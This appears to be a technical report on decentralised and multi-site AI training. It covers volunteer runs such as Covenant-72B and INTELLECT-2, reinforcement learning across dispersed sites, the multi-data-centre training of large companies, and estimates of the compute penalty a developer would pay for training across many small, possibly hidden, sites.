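In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as Grok 4. It found that compute in these runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold a year at the frontier. The early runs were tiny. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which volunteers did in 22 days what eight V100 chips could have done in a little over three months.

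If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, or around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubted that they could grow so fast for so long, and concluded that they would not catch up this decade. It looked at two precedents for how much computing power strangers might pool:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days, that would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
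- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these precedents, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, enough for three to six more years of fast growth. At 20-fold growth a year, however, a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, and a 50-fold increase about 16 months. Fast growth would therefore end sooner than Epoch AI suggests, which makes its forecast more secure.

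Growth has since slowed. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues published in March 2026, took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024. That is just under 5-fold growth a year, roughly the same as at the frontier. If compute had grown 20-fold a year over that period, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times what Covenant-72B used.

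No larger decentralised run appears to have finished since Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a May 2026 demonstration that trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines over the internet but did not produce a finished model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a far larger run using the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. By August, the result was a 10-billion-parameter model. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants competed for 70 days to improve the best existing version, and each improvement replaced the last. They therefore took turns rather than training the model jointly in one run.

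Ordinary open projects have moved further ahead. Marin, which has ten full-time staff, began training a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters in August 2026, on a planned 18 trillion tokens. The run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. If the compute used in frontier runs has kept growing 5-fold a year since Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, it is now closer to 10,000 times that of Covenant-72B than 1,000 times.

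Epoch AI also estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. The token count and training time given by Lidin and colleagues imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres.

The models are behind in quality too. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

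### Volunteers compared with a single developer

A developer training in secret across its own sites would avoid some of the volunteers' efficiency losses, partly because it could trust its machines and use nearly all of their work. In Covenant-72B, a validator program applied participants' updates to the model and checked whether the model's loss fell. To catch people who copied others' work, it also checked that each update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and the model used 16.9 of them, so participants used about 1.4 times as much machine time as the model benefited from. Some of the unused updates were spares, because each round merged at most 20.

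Pluralis also lost some efficiency to precautions. It allowed only its own machines to calculate the averages, and checked that every new machine ran unmodified software. A new machine then spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before its work counted. Machines joined 669 times during the run, so catching up may have taken up to 9 per cent of the contributors' machine time.

Volunteers also join and leave as their incentives change. Fewer people joined Covenant-72B than its organisers had planned, so they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to extend the run until it reached its token target. BlockEden.xyz reports that the value of the network's crypto token peaked at more than $1.5 billion, and that Covenant AI's team left Bittensor after the run. Pluralis instead had too many volunteers. It capped contributors at 60 and never admitted 404 of the 612 computers that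 asked to join. A single developer would know in advance how many chips it had, but would have to pay for all of them.

Machines with one owner would probably also drop out of a run less often. Contributors left the Pluralis run 607 times in about five weeks. INTELLECT-1 had to go back to a saved checkpoint after losing four of its 12 machines at once.

Mixed hardware also reduces efficiency. In the Pluralis run, the most powerful type of card processed 95 batches a minute, while a weaker type processed 108, partly because the weaker cards tended to have faster connections. A single owner could use the same chips at every site. Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips to test its system under difficult conditions, so the method can probably run more efficiently than this.

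In other ways, the volunteer runs had easier conditions than a hidden developer might. INTELLECT-1 merged the work of at most 14 replicas at a time and Covenant-72B at most 20, while a developer with hundreds of small sites might need many more, and in experiments the penalty rose quickly at high replica counts. The volunteer runs also had good connections. INTELLECT-1 ran in data centres, and Pluralis required download speeds of at least 200 megabits per second, with a median of 703. Public runs can also ask strangers for help and publish their problems as they happen, which a secret project could not.

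## Reinforcement learning across dispersed sites

Most public training runs over the internet were pretraining runs, in which a model learns by predicting ordinary text. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL suits dispersed sites much better than pretraining because most of the work needs very little communication between sites.

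In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the software compares each score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before a final rescaling. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

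### Where the machine time goes

Training on an attempt takes more arithmetic than generating it, because the backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass. But Epoch AI explains that generating usually takes more chip time, because the model writes one token at a time and reading from memory limits the chip's speed more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their rated speed in RL and 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining.

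The machines that generate attempts at problems do not need to exchange data with one another. Each one receives problems and a recent copy of the model, and sends back text. At four bytes per token, 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 160 megabytes. The trainer, the group of chips that updates the model, still needs fast internal links, but it can stay at one site.

### Sending out new parameters

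After an update, the machines that generate text need the new parameters, which are far larger than the text. The table compares this transfer with the gradient exchange in pretraining for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3.

| Data each site transfers per update | Size | Business line, 10 gigabits per second | Home line, 60 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining gradients at 32 bits | 5.4 TB | 72 minutes | 8 days |
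| New parameters for RL at 16 bits | 1.3 TB | 18 minutes | 50 hours |
| Changed parameters only, compressed 60-fold | 22 GB | 18 seconds | 50 minutes |

RL also leaves more time for each transfer. A 100-day pretraining run like V3's has only about 37 seconds for each update, while the RL runs that Prime Intellect has described took 20 to 25 minutes per step.

The last row is possible because each update changes very few of the 16-bit parameter values. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99 per cent stay the same. The 16-bit format rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value. Most parameters lie between 0.01 and 1, so a change must usually exceed 0.00004 to alter the 16-bit value, while a typical RL update moves a parameter by about 0.000003. The trainer keeps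 a more precise copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit value.

The generating machines can download only the changed values and rebuild the model exactly, so this compression doesn't affect learning. In a live run over the public internet, Miahi and Belilovsky cut the update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured reductions of about 60- to 101-fold on models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

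### Learning from an old model

In asynchronous RL, the generating machines keep working with a model that is a few updates old while the new parameters are being transferred. If the trainer instead waited for attempts from the newest model, it would sit idle during every transfer and every round of generation.

*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for how many generating machines are needed to keep the trainer busy. Suppose an update takes 25 minutes and new parameters take 15 minutes to arrive. If the trainer sends parameters after every update, the machines have 10 minutes in every 25 to produce a batch, so the developer needs 2.5 times as many machines as with instant transfers. If it sends them after every fourth update, the machines have 85 minutes in every 100 to produce four batches, and the developer needs only 1.2 times as many. The rule may overestimate the number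 needed, because machines can keep generating during a download. However, less frequent transfers mean the trainer learns from older attempts.

Old attempts are a problem because they show how an earlier version of the model behaved. In tests before the INTELLECT-2 run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well with a lag of up to four training steps as with none. In the *ECHO-2* tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, results stayed within roughly 5 per cent of ordinary training at lags of up to six steps, but training became unstable at a lag of 11.

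Stability depends on the learning rate as well as the lag. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that the highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the interval between transfers. Quadrupling the interval means cutting the learning rate to about a quarter, which may slow learning. Unstable runs often improved for a while before they collapsed, and a lower learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a short test can make a long lag look safe.

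Changes to the training method can extend the safe range of lag. *GAC* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a lag of 16 steps and a correction to its gradients averaged 53.7 per cent on seven reasoning tests, compared with 53.8 per cent with no lag. Rival methods scored 4 to 5 points lower, and uncorrected GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32. *Stale but Stable* (2026) presents a method that limits how much the stalest data can change the model.

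*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that simply discarding the oldest attempts would remove too many attempts at hard problems, because these tend to need longer answers, which take longer to write.

The lags in these studies are not directly comparable, because a "step" can include several updates. Each INTELLECT-2 step contained eight, so its two-step lag meant about 16 updates. The studies also used small models and mostly measured whether training stayed stable. They do not show how much extra compute a run trained on old attempts needs to match one trained on fresh attempts.

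### INTELLECT-2

The largest decentralised RL run that Epoch AI identified in December 2025 was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. A trusted cluster updated the model, while volunteers' machines generated attempts at the problems. According to Epoch AI, over 800 machines contributed. They ranged widely in speed, and the software could use consumer graphics cards as well as servers full of H100s.

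Each step used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. A network of relay servers passed the new parameters to the volunteers in pieces, so machines could start downloading before the whole file had reached the relays. The 62-gigabyte file took 14 minutes on average to transfer, or about 590 megabits per second. After the transfer, it took 22 to 29 minutes to get enough checked attempts for a batch, and training on a batch took 21 to 22 minutes. The trainer would have been idle at least half the time if it had waited for attempts from the newest model, but with a two-step lag it was almost always busy.

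Because the volunteers were strangers, Prime Intellect checked their work in several ways:

- Each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values as it wrote. A trusted machine recalculated a sample of these, up to 100 times faster than the original generation, which would expose a wrong or simplified model.
- The software assigned problems by a fixed formula, so nobody could pick easy ones.
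- Answers had to end naturally or reach the length limit, so that volunteers could not save work by stopping early.

Volunteers who failed a check lost their place and paid a penalty. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1 per cent.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generating attempts took 4.5 times as much compute as training on them. They give the ratio in FLOP, but it probably refers to the machines' rated capacity. Training on an attempt takes at least three times as many operations as generating it, so a 4.5-to-1 ratio in actual operations would mean that the trainer used fewer than one attempt in 13. The software did discard groups of attempts with identical scores, which increased the generating work.

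The quality gains were small. The table shows scores on tests of mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA) and following instructions (IFEval).

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which had already been through extensive RL. They also found that 32-billion-parameter models became unstable more easily than small ones, so the lag tests on small models may be too optimistic. There was no matching run at a single site, so the results cannot show how much efficiency was lost by dispersing the training, but they do show that slow links need not leave the trainer idle.

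### Back to one site

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, at one site. Over two months, it used a cluster of 512 H200 chips to improve GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). During RL, 16 machines trained the model and 44 generated attempts at tasks.

Senghaas and colleagues give no reason for using a single site, and their software can generate attempts across several clusters. But some features of the run favoured a single site. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on example answers using all 512 chips, which needs fast links between the chips. The model takes up about 212 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, too much for most volunteers' machines. The generating machines also loaded new parameters partway through their answers, and without this each step took more than twice as long.

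Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spread its RL across regions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its generating clusters in the United States and Europe had no direct connection to the training cluster, and downloaded compressed parameter changes from ordinary cloud storage after every training step. The starting model, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters, so asynchronous RL over long distances already works on very large models, at least between well-equipped clusters. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch using Colossus 2, a data-centre complex with about a million H100-equivalents.

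### Large models and demanding tasks

Small sites may not have enough memory to hold a frontier model, even if they only use it to generate text. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, and generation needs additional memory for the text in progress. Those 2 terabytes are an eighth of what training needs, but still more than many small sites have.

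Several sites could each hold some of the model's layers, but every new token would then have to pass through every site. With eight sites and a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds between neighbours, the network would add about 0.4 seconds per token, or over an hour for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Working on many answers at once could keep the sites busy, but it would not remove the delay for each answer. At INTELLECT-2's pace, the trainer would complete three steps during the delay for a 10,000-token answer.

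Some tasks also need ordinary processors and storage to run the model's code. INTELLECT-3 ran this code in over 4,000 isolated test environments at once, and its software-engineering tasks drew on more than 20,000 prepared environments and allowed up to 200 rounds of actions. INTELLECT-2 ran code on the volunteers' own machines, but only for simple programming problems. A developer with small sites would need processors and storage at each one, or a fast connection to a place that has them. Longer tasks also make the attempts more out of date by the time the trainer receives them.

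A very large run might also need more than one site for the trainer, and splitting the trainer is harder in RL than in pretraining. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with four trainers and DiLoCo, and their results mostly came close to those of ordinary data parallelism. The longest stable interval they found between synchronizations was eight steps, or four for one model, because at longer intervals the generating machines' copy of the model fell too far behind each trainer's.

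### How the share of RL changes the penalty

If pretraining and RL have different compute penalties, the overall penalty depends on how the developer divides the compute between them:

overall penalty = pretraining share × pretraining penalty + RL share × RL penalty

Here each share is that of a single-site run. The table assumes that RL has no penalty, which is the best case.

| RL share of compute | Overall, if the pretraining penalty is 1.5 | Overall, if the pretraining penalty is 3 |
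|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 85% | 1.08 | 1.3 |

The 85 per cent row uses Cursor's figure for Composer 2.5, a later model on the same base. That figure is probably near the upper end, because it also covers additional training other than RL, and another company, Moonshot, paid for the base model. If RL had a penalty of 1.2, the overall penalty in that row would be about 1.25 instead of 1.08.

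Public evidence on RL's share at the largest companies is much weaker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift towards RL after GPT-4. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all the gains over 18 months came from RL and other post-training. But it adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so RL's share could fall again. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that data on scaling RL is thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient.

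RL takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP because chips run further below their rated speed in RL than in pretraining. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions, the same number of operations takes twice as long in RL. A run that used half its FLOP for RL would therefore spend about two thirds of its chip time on it.

All of this depends on a strong base model. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor's model did better in RL when its pretraining loss was lower. A developer who accepted a weaker base model to avoid the pretraining penalty would probably also get less out of RL. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all started from models that other companies had published, which avoids the penalty but limits a developer to the best published one.

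## Multi-site training by the large AI companies

Cursor and Prime Intellect built on models that other companies had published, but the companies that make frontier models have to pretrain their own. Several of them have outgrown a single data centre and now divide pretraining between a few very large sites, joined by fibre that they own or reserve. In the runs whose methods are public, the replicas exchange gradients at every update and so stay identical. The compute penalty should therefore be 1, and the companies lose only time and money. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and they have published few measurements.

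### Runs across several data centres

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. According to *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the model, Google divided each replica among the chips of a "superpod", a group of its own TPUs with very fast internal links, and used data parallelism between superpods. Google judged the links between its data centres good enough for ordinary lockstep training. According to *multicluster training*, an outside analyst's collection of company statements, each superpod had 4,096 chips and trained one replica.

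Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with several groups of 8,960 newer chips each. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Even so, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives its goodput as 93 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

Those figures show that failures need not severely disrupt a lockstep run over several data centres, but they do not separate the losses caused by splitting the run from other losses. Google had already used several data centres for Gemini Ultra, so the drop is more likely due to the larger number of chips. Goodput also measures a run against its own normal speed, so the 93 per cent would not reflect any slowdown that the links between data centres caused in every step.

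The data centres may also have been close together. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, estimated from Gemini 2.5's likely compute that the model needed between 2 and 20 of these groups, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts in total. It suspects that the groups were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

OpenAI has described its multi-site run in less detail. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by an outside commentator, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so "We had to go to multicluster training". After the engineers resolved several early problems, performance improved greatly and the predicted length of the run fell from about two years to something manageable. The notes don't distinguish problems caused by using several clusters from those of very large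 runs in general, and they give no distances between sites. An OpenAI paper quoted in *multicluster training* mentions jobs that fill several data centres "in the same grid", but these could still be far apart, since a power grid can cover half a continent.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs across several. Li and colleagues report high GPU utilisation for these larger jobs but give no figure. They report a delay between buildings of 85 microseconds or less for 99 per cent of messages. Light travels only 17 kilometres through fibre in that time, so the buildings were close together.

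### Keeping most traffic inside a building

Li and colleagues explain that Meta keeps tensor parallelism and the division of experts among chips within one zone of a building, because both need the fastest links. Pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic crosses from one building to another. The links between buildings can carry between an eighth and a third of what the machines could send at full speed, which network engineers call oversubscription.

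Low-bandwidth links cause little delay because most of the gradient exchange overlaps with the backward pass. The chips are idle only during the exchange for the first layer, which the backward pass reaches last.

This arrangement works less well for mixture-of-experts models, whose replicas must exchange gradients for every expert. In a test on 128 H100s with links at a sixteenth of full speed, a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts trained 49 per cent faster with pipeline parallelism between the clusters than with data parallelism. On another cluster, a 17-billion-parameter model without experts trained 28 per cent faster with data parallelism than with pipeline parallelism. The better layout therefore depends on the model and the links, and a developer training a model with many experts might not choose Meta's.

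Longer distances reduce training efficiency more when the network loses data. Li and colleagues simulated a 100,000-GPU run with network delays of 50 microseconds and 1 millisecond. The longer delay corresponds to about 200 kilometres of fibre.

| Packets lost | Extra time per update, data parallelism between buildings | Extra time per update, pipeline parallelism between buildings |
|---|---|---|
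| None | 7% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 30% | 93% |

The simulated equipment responded to a lost packet by resending everything after it. Over a long link it detects the loss later, so it has more to resend. Better recovery methods would reduce the damage, and NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn shows that careful engineering can make such distances nearly harmless. A developer relying on ordinary internet connections would face a harder problem, since Li and colleagues cite loss rates of 0.1 to 10 per cent on long-distance networks.

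Meta could cut the traffic much further by compressing gradients or synchronising less often. But Li and colleagues write that they consider only methods that don't change the results of training, because other methods would make the model harder to tune and debug. Google has been more willing to experiment, and has tested Decoupled DiLoCo across four American regions.

### Private networks between distant sites

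Microsoft has gone furthest in linking distant sites. Its Fairwater data centre near Atlanta opened in October 2025 and connects directly to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, a distance that light in fibre covers in about 6 milliseconds. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it chose a distant second site because of the availability of land and power, and in *Infinite scale* (2025) that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

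Inside each site, the GPUs communicate at 800 gigabits per second. Microsoft connects its sites with a dedicated optical network for AI work, and says it added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in a speech quoted in *multicluster training* that the network can carry up to 400 terabits per second. If two sites could use all of that capacity, they could exchange 16-bit gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about 27 milliseconds. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's plan, the exchange would take 2.9 seconds, more than half the computing time of each update.

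Microsoft describes its sites as working together on one job, but it also says the network lets it assign pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to different sites, which requires much less communication. A link between two sites is therefore weak evidence that a single pretraining run spans both. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said developers needed to be able to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". This suggests such runs were still rare in late 2025. Microsoft does not say in either article how much slower a run split between Wisconsin and Atlanta would be.

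Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio is more compact. It will use a gigawatt when complete, and Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes it as several data-centre buildings in one region. Meta joins the buildings with a layer of large switches. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, gives the layer's capacity as 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, three to eight times the capacity of the links in Epoch AI's plan. So networks of that capacity are feasible, at least over short distances.

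In April 2026, Google announced a network called Virgo. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) says that Virgo can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites, which would take at least eight data centres of that size. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google claims "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips and a goodput target above 97 per cent. These claims describe what the equipment can do, and Google does not link them to a finished training run.

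Interest in such networks grew during autumn 2026. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) report in *OCP Summit 2026* that Meta has built regional backbones for distances beyond the reach of its Prometheus design. They describe Meta's latest networks as supporting its new Muse models, but do not say whether any of those models were trained at several sites. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on links between regions.

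### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

None of these companies has published a full account of what a large run over many distant sites would cost. Epoch AI's design of October 2025 fills part of that gap. It gives each of its 23 sites 300 to 800 megawatts and works out in steps how fast the links between them must be:

1. Ten gigawatts can power about 51,000 racks of 72 NVIDIA chips, or 3.7 million chips.
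2. If these chips reach 30 per cent of their rated speed for 100 days, they perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.
3. That is enough to train the plan's 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens.
4. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million updates of about 4.8 seconds each.
5. To add no more than 5 per cent to the training time, the sites must finish each exchange within about a quarter of a second.
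6. Links of 6 petabits per second between neighbours achieve this with a little time to spare.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the network.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying fibre underground | 4,800 km at $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| Fibre and casing | 120 pairs of strands, $6,700 per km | $32 million |
| Switches | about 240 at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| **Whole network** | | **about $410 million** |
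| Data-centre construction | 10 gigawatts | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | 51,000 at $3 million | $150 billion |

The network adds less than 0.5 per cent to the cost of construction, and less than 0.2 per cent once the chips are included.

This estimate is probably too low, because the list of costs omits the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light at each end of a fibre. Each would carry 800 gigabits per second, so the ring would need about 345,000 of them. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, four times as much as everything else in the network. The total would still be about 2.4 per cent of the construction cost, so the network could cost several times what Epoch AI estimated without changing its conclusion that splitting the run is cheap.

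Building the network might be harder than paying for it. The ring would contain about 1.15 million kilometres of fibre, counting each strand separately. That is six times what Microsoft added in a year, if Microsoft's figure also counts strands. The route would cross many states and need permits in each.

The 100-day schedule also leaves out hardware failures. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 3.7 million chips would have a failure about every 50 seconds. A single campus with as many chips would have the same problem, so this casts doubt on keeping any run of this size in lockstep, whether or not it is split across sites.

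### Why companies build large sites first

Although the calculated losses are small, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus because it is simpler to manage and more flexible. Any training method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a future method that needs constant communication might not work for a company with chips spread over 23 sites.

Epoch AI also adds to the case for splitting a run to get enough electricity:

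- Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer, because AI demand could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. They can replace a smaller customer more easily.
- Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.
- The existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, according to a study that Epoch AI cites, if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered over many places.

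Epoch AI predicted that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and would link sites of several hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each to reach totals above 10 gigawatts. This prediction has been only loosely accurate so far. Microsoft linked two distant sites well before it needed 10 gigawatts, and Meta was already spreading training jobs across neighbouring buildings at 100,000 GPUs. Others are still pursuing single campuses, and the data-centre company Crusoe designed one in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts.

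### From very large sites to small ones

Developers with many small sites can learn from the companies that distance alone causes little efficiency loss. The rest of the companies' experience is less relevant to them because it involves much larger sites. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design has 300 megawatts and about 110,000 chips, more than the whole cluster on which Meta and its partners tested fault-tolerant training. Epoch AI also considered dividing the run among 1,000 or more sites, but concluded that this would need different methods and bring almost no benefit, except perhaps concealment.

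The design works poorly with small sites because each site's links must carry a full set of gradients, however few chips the site has. Each site in the ring needs 12 petabits per second to communicate with its two neighbours. The racks at the 300-megawatt site can send 44 petabits per second, which leaves plenty for traffic inside the site. If the same run were split across 1,000 sites of 10 megawatts, the roughly 51 racks at each site could send only 1.5 petabits per second. Special network equipment could halve the load on the racks, but they would still be far too slow.

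At the assumed price, the transceivers for one site would cost $75 million, whether the site had 300 megawatts or 10. That is about 3 per cent of the construction cost of the 300-megawatt site, but more than 80 per cent of the $90 million cost of building the 10-megawatt site.

Large sites with private fibre are also hard to hide. Epoch AI has tracked the construction of Meta's Prometheus cluster from outside and estimates that it now uses 471 megawatts and holds the equivalent of 536,000 H100s, even though Meta has spread it over tents, rented facilities and ordinary data-centre buildings along a business park. Meta announced Prometheus, and an unannounced project would be harder to find, but a company laying thousands of kilometres of new cable would have to deal with landowners, contractors and permit offices along the whole route.

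Smaller models need much less bandwidth, but training even a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in lockstep would take far more than a business internet line provides. A developer without faster links would have to compress its updates or synchronise less often, and would then incur the compute penalty that the companies avoid by training in lockstep.

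## Estimates of the extra chips, money and time

A developer who spread a run over many small sites would suffer several losses at once. One rough way to combine them is to multiply a factor for each:

total penalty = replicas × interval × compression × model size × idle time

Each factor is the chip time a run needs with that loss, divided by the chip time it would need without it. The first four factors cover weaker learning, and their product is the compute penalty. The last factor covers the time chips spend waiting for data.

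The product is accurate only if each factor measures the further loss once the earlier ones are in place. Sarfi and colleagues' tests on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas show the chain:

| Step | Loss | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.69 | |
| Eight replicas, exchange every 15 steps | 2.76 | 1.7 |
| Exchange every 50 steps | 2.81 | 1.5 |
| Also send only 1.56% of values | 2.89 | 1.8 |

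The three factors multiply to about 4.5. Compression did no harm in the 15-step runs, so a developer who relied on those runs would leave out the last factor and expect a total of about 2.5. Estimates that combine separate experiments can therefore miss a large part of the efficiency loss.

### Ten sites and a thousand sites

The next table applies the formula to two generic cases in which every site trains its own replica. Values marked (e) are extrapolations. The others come from experiments or public runs with 8 to 20 replicas, mostly on small models.

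| Factor | 10 sites, low | 10 sites, high | 1,000 sites, low | 1,000 sites, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 1.6 (e) | 1.75 (e) | 3.8 (e) | 5.4 (e) |
| Interval | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.05 (e) | 1.5 (e) |
| Compression | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 (e) | 1.8 (e) |
| Model size | 1.0 | 1.6 (e) | 1.0 | 2.7 (e) |
| Idle time | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.06 (e) | 1.2 (e) |
| **Compute penalty** | **1.7** | **7.6** | **4.0** | **39** |
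| **Total penalty** | **1.8** | **9** | **4.2** | **47** |

The values come from the following evidence:

- **Replicas:** The low values assume, as Epoch AI does, that every doubling of the replicas multiplies the penalty equally. The high values use the single formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their runs, which puts the loss 2.7 per cent higher at 10 replicas and 8.3 per cent higher at 1,000.
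- **Interval:** The replica factor already includes an exchange every 30 steps, so this factor counts only the harm from waiting longer. In Horoi and colleagues' tests of DiLoCo, it was about 1.05 at 60 steps and 1.5 at 240.
- **Compression:** Thérien and colleagues lost no quality with 4-bit values. The high value is the last step in Sarfi and colleagues' chain.
- **Model size:** The factor is 1 if every site can hold the model the developer wants. Otherwise the developer could overtrain a smaller one, and the high values are the cost of 10-fold and 30-fold overtraining.
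- **Idle time:** Covenant-72B's chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time, and INTELLECT-1's were busy 83 per cent of the time when its machines were spread worldwide.

At 1,000 sites, the number of replicas matters most. Without that factor, the low total would fall from 4.2 to 1.1 and the high total from 47 to about 9. At 10 sites, the low total is also mostly due to replicas, but replicas, interval, compression and model size contribute about equally to the high total.

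The high totals assume that every factor takes its high value at once, which is unlikely. If only one of the interval, the compression and the model size took its high value and the rest stayed low, the total would be 2.5 to 3.2 for 10 sites and 6 to 11 for 1,000.

Even the low totals might be too high for large models. Charles and colleagues measured a penalty of only 1.26 for eight replicas of their 2.4-billion-parameter model. Using that figure would reduce the low total for 10 sites to about 1.4.

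The estimates for 1,000 sites are much less certain because no experiment has used a comparable number of replicas. In the nearest tests, on small models with 96 to 128 replicas, penalties ranged from slightly below the extrapolations to far above them.

A developer also could not freely choose the low value for every factor. If the sites trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in 20-second steps and exchanged 4-bit values every 60 steps, each exchange would move about 5.4 trillion bits per site. That would require 4.5 gigabits per second even if the chips kept computing throughout the transfer. On slower links, the developer would have to accept more idle time, exchange values less often or compress them more.

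Charles and colleagues simulated training a model of that size with an exchange every 100 steps and no overlap. A link of 41 gigabits per second kept the chips busy 90 per cent of the time, an idle factor of 1.1. At 4.3 gigabits per second they were busy half the time, and the factor was 2.

### Power and cooling in small facilities

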